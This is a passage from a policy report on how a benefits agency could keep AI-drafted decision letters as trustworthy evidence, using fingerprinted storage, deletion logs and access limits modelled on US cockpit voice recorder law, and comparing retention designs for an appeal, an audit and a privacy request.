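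The two years should run from the date of the notice, and a challenge to the decision should stop the deletion. Disability appeals take anywhere from four or five months to several years, according to *How Long Will My Claim/Appeal Take?* (Zellmer, 2019), a lawyer's guide for US veterans that was updated in June 2026. If the agency's software ignored pending appeals, it could delete the drafts while the claimant waited for a hearing.

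### What makes a saved draft trustworthy

A saved draft is good evidence only if other people can check that it is the text the officer saw. The agency should store each draft with:

- the officer's user account and the time
- the name and version of the model
- the prompts, and links to the files the tool received
- a link to the signed letter
- a fingerprint made when the tool produced the draft.

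The links have to lead to the files as they were that day. Suppose a clerk mistyped the claimant's income as $2,900, the tool copied that figure correctly, and another clerk later fixed the file. An auditor who opened the current file would see $2,090 and wrongly blame the tool. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore recommend that organisations freeze dated versions of any documents an AI system consults.

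They also recommend standard forensic practice for anything saved: fingerprint it on collection, store it where nobody can change it, and log every transfer. The fingerprints need protection too, because an officer who could edit both a draft and its fingerprint could make them match. The agency could give copies of the fingerprints to its records office and include each fingerprint in the calculation of the next. Anyone who altered or removed an old record would then have to recalculate every later fingerprint, and the new ones would not match the records office's copies.

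A log of deletions should record who or what deleted each draft, when, and under which rule, but not the draft's text. With such a log, the agency could show the claimant that its software had deleted the drafts on schedule, which can otherwise look the same as someone removing them the day after the appeal arrived.

If staff file an AI text as a final record without checking it, the National Archives of Australia wants the title or notes to include a warning that AI generated the text and that nobody has confirmed its content.

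The agency has to rely on the provider for the model version, because an outsider has no practical way yet to confirm which model produced a given text. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 technical methods of governing AI systems in use and examined three providers in detail. Two of them already sign some records of their agents' work so that they can detect tampering, but none of the three offers signatures that a third party can check independently. Ansari estimates that hardware-backed certificates for each output are roughly five to ten years away. The provider's word is probably good enough for an ordinary benefits appeal, but it would be much less satisfactory in a lawsuit that blamed the provider's model.

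### Keeping a recording without publishing it: the cockpit precedent

Even with secure storage, someone has to decide who may read the drafts. US aviation law has dealt with a similar problem since the 1960s, because cockpit voice recorders capture what pilots say at work, including remarks they wouldn't want their employer or the public to hear.

A cockpit voice recorder runs in a loop, replacing the oldest sound with the newest. *Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires an operator to save the recording for at least 60 days after an accident or serious incident that ends the flight. This system keeps everything for a short time and requires the operator to stop the deletion when something goes wrong.

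On most aircraft, the cockpit voice recorder has kept only the last two hours of sound, which has often been too little. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over two other aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the pilots' conversation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and later reported at least 14 more.

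The Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extends the recording loop to 25 hours on new aircraft. The agency estimated that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one. Congress has also required 25-hour recording on existing airliners by May 2030. As with AI drafts, investigators were losing evidence that would have cost little to keep, because nobody knew in time that it mattered.

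Longer cockpit recordings are more acceptable to pilots if the law restricts their use. One section of the U.S. Code limits what the NTSB may publish from them, and another limits what people can obtain for a lawsuit.

| Who | What they may do | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Use the recording to investigate and to recommend safety changes. It must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant | Publish the recording itself |
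| A party to a lawsuit | Obtain the recording if a judge reviews it privately and finds it necessary for a fair trial | Obtain it through ordinary discovery, or use it outside the case |
| FAA | Use the recording to help find the cause | Use it to fine a pilot or act against a pilot's licence |
| The airline | Decide for itself how to use the recording once it gets it back, as far as FAA is concerned | FAA sets no limits |

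A judge can release a recording only if the published transcript has proved insufficient for a fair trial, not just because the recording would be interesting or convenient to have. The order must restrict the recording to people who need it for the case, and the court must keep it under seal if it becomes evidence.

The FAA promised not to use recordings for penalties partly because it wanted operators to install recorders in aircraft that did not legally need them, as it explained in an earlier rule. A benefits agency has a similar reason to make such a promise, since officers who fear punishment for their prompts can switch to a chatbot on their own phones.

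These protections are weakest against the employer. When FAA proposed the 25-hour loop, 37 commenters raised privacy concerns. Some pilots and unions feared leaks and discipline, and a few commenters warned that pilots would speak less openly to each other, which could cause accidents. FAA answered that nobody had reported the agency misusing a recording, and that pilots should take any concerns about airlines to the airlines. That answer fairly describes FAA's legal powers, but it does little to reassure a pilot whose main worry is the airline. In the benefits case, the employer holds the drafts from the start, so a rule that restrained only outside investigators would not protect officers from the reader they have most reason to fear.

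Besides the limits on managers and other readers suggested earlier, the agency could publish only relevant extracts, as the NTSB does. But it should not require claimants who sue to convince a judge that a fair trial is impossible without the drafts, as people seeking cockpit recordings must. The benefits drafts are about the claimant's own money, while a cockpit recording mostly captures the pilots' own conversation, and a passenger's family can often make its case from the transcript and other crash evidence.

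The agency also could not create equally strong protection by itself. The restrictions on cockpit recordings bind courts and the NTSB because Congress enacted them, and an internal policy does not have the force of a statute.

### The benefits case under each design

The table assumes that the agency keeps everything for 90 days under the first design, and keeps the material covered by each of the next three for two years. In month fourteen, the claimant appeals and asks to see the personal data in the drafts and have it deleted. In the same month, auditors want to know how well officers reviewed the past year's AI drafts.

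| Design | The appeal | The wider audit | The privacy request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for 90 days | No drafts. The agency can correct the income from the letter and the file | Possible only for the last three months | Easy to answer, since the agency has nothing left to show or delete |
| First AI draft and final text | Shows that the tool's draft already had $2,900, but not whether the officer typed it | Possible, but misleading where officers generated several drafts | The agency can show one draft, and has kept no prompts with pasted medical reports |
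| All versions, for refusals only | Shows where the error arose | Possible for refusals, but not for approvals | The agency can show everything, but would probably refuse to delete it during the appeal |
| Random 5 percent of decisions | A 1 in 20 chance that the drafts exist | Possible for every type of decision | Usually nothing to show. If the claimant is in the sample, deletion could distort the audit |
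| Fingerprints only | Useful only if someone else kept a copy | Impossible | Almost nothing to show, though a fingerprint may still count as personal data |

Deleting drafts from a random sample on request could bias it, because people who know their letter was wrong may be more likely to ask. The remaining drafts would then make the agency's officers look better than they were. Replacing names with codes would protect the privacy of most of these claimants without biasing the sample, although a claimant with a legal right to deletion could still insist on it.

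The agency can combine designs. For example, it could keep all versions for refusals for two years and add a random sample of approvals so that auditors could also find overpayments. Fingerprints would make both sets more trustworthy at almost no cost. But the agency has to assign someone to set the software to recognise refusals, someone to stop the deletion when an appeal arrives, and someone to read the sample. If nobody is assigned to read the sample, the agency will be storing claimants' personal data for audits that never take place.
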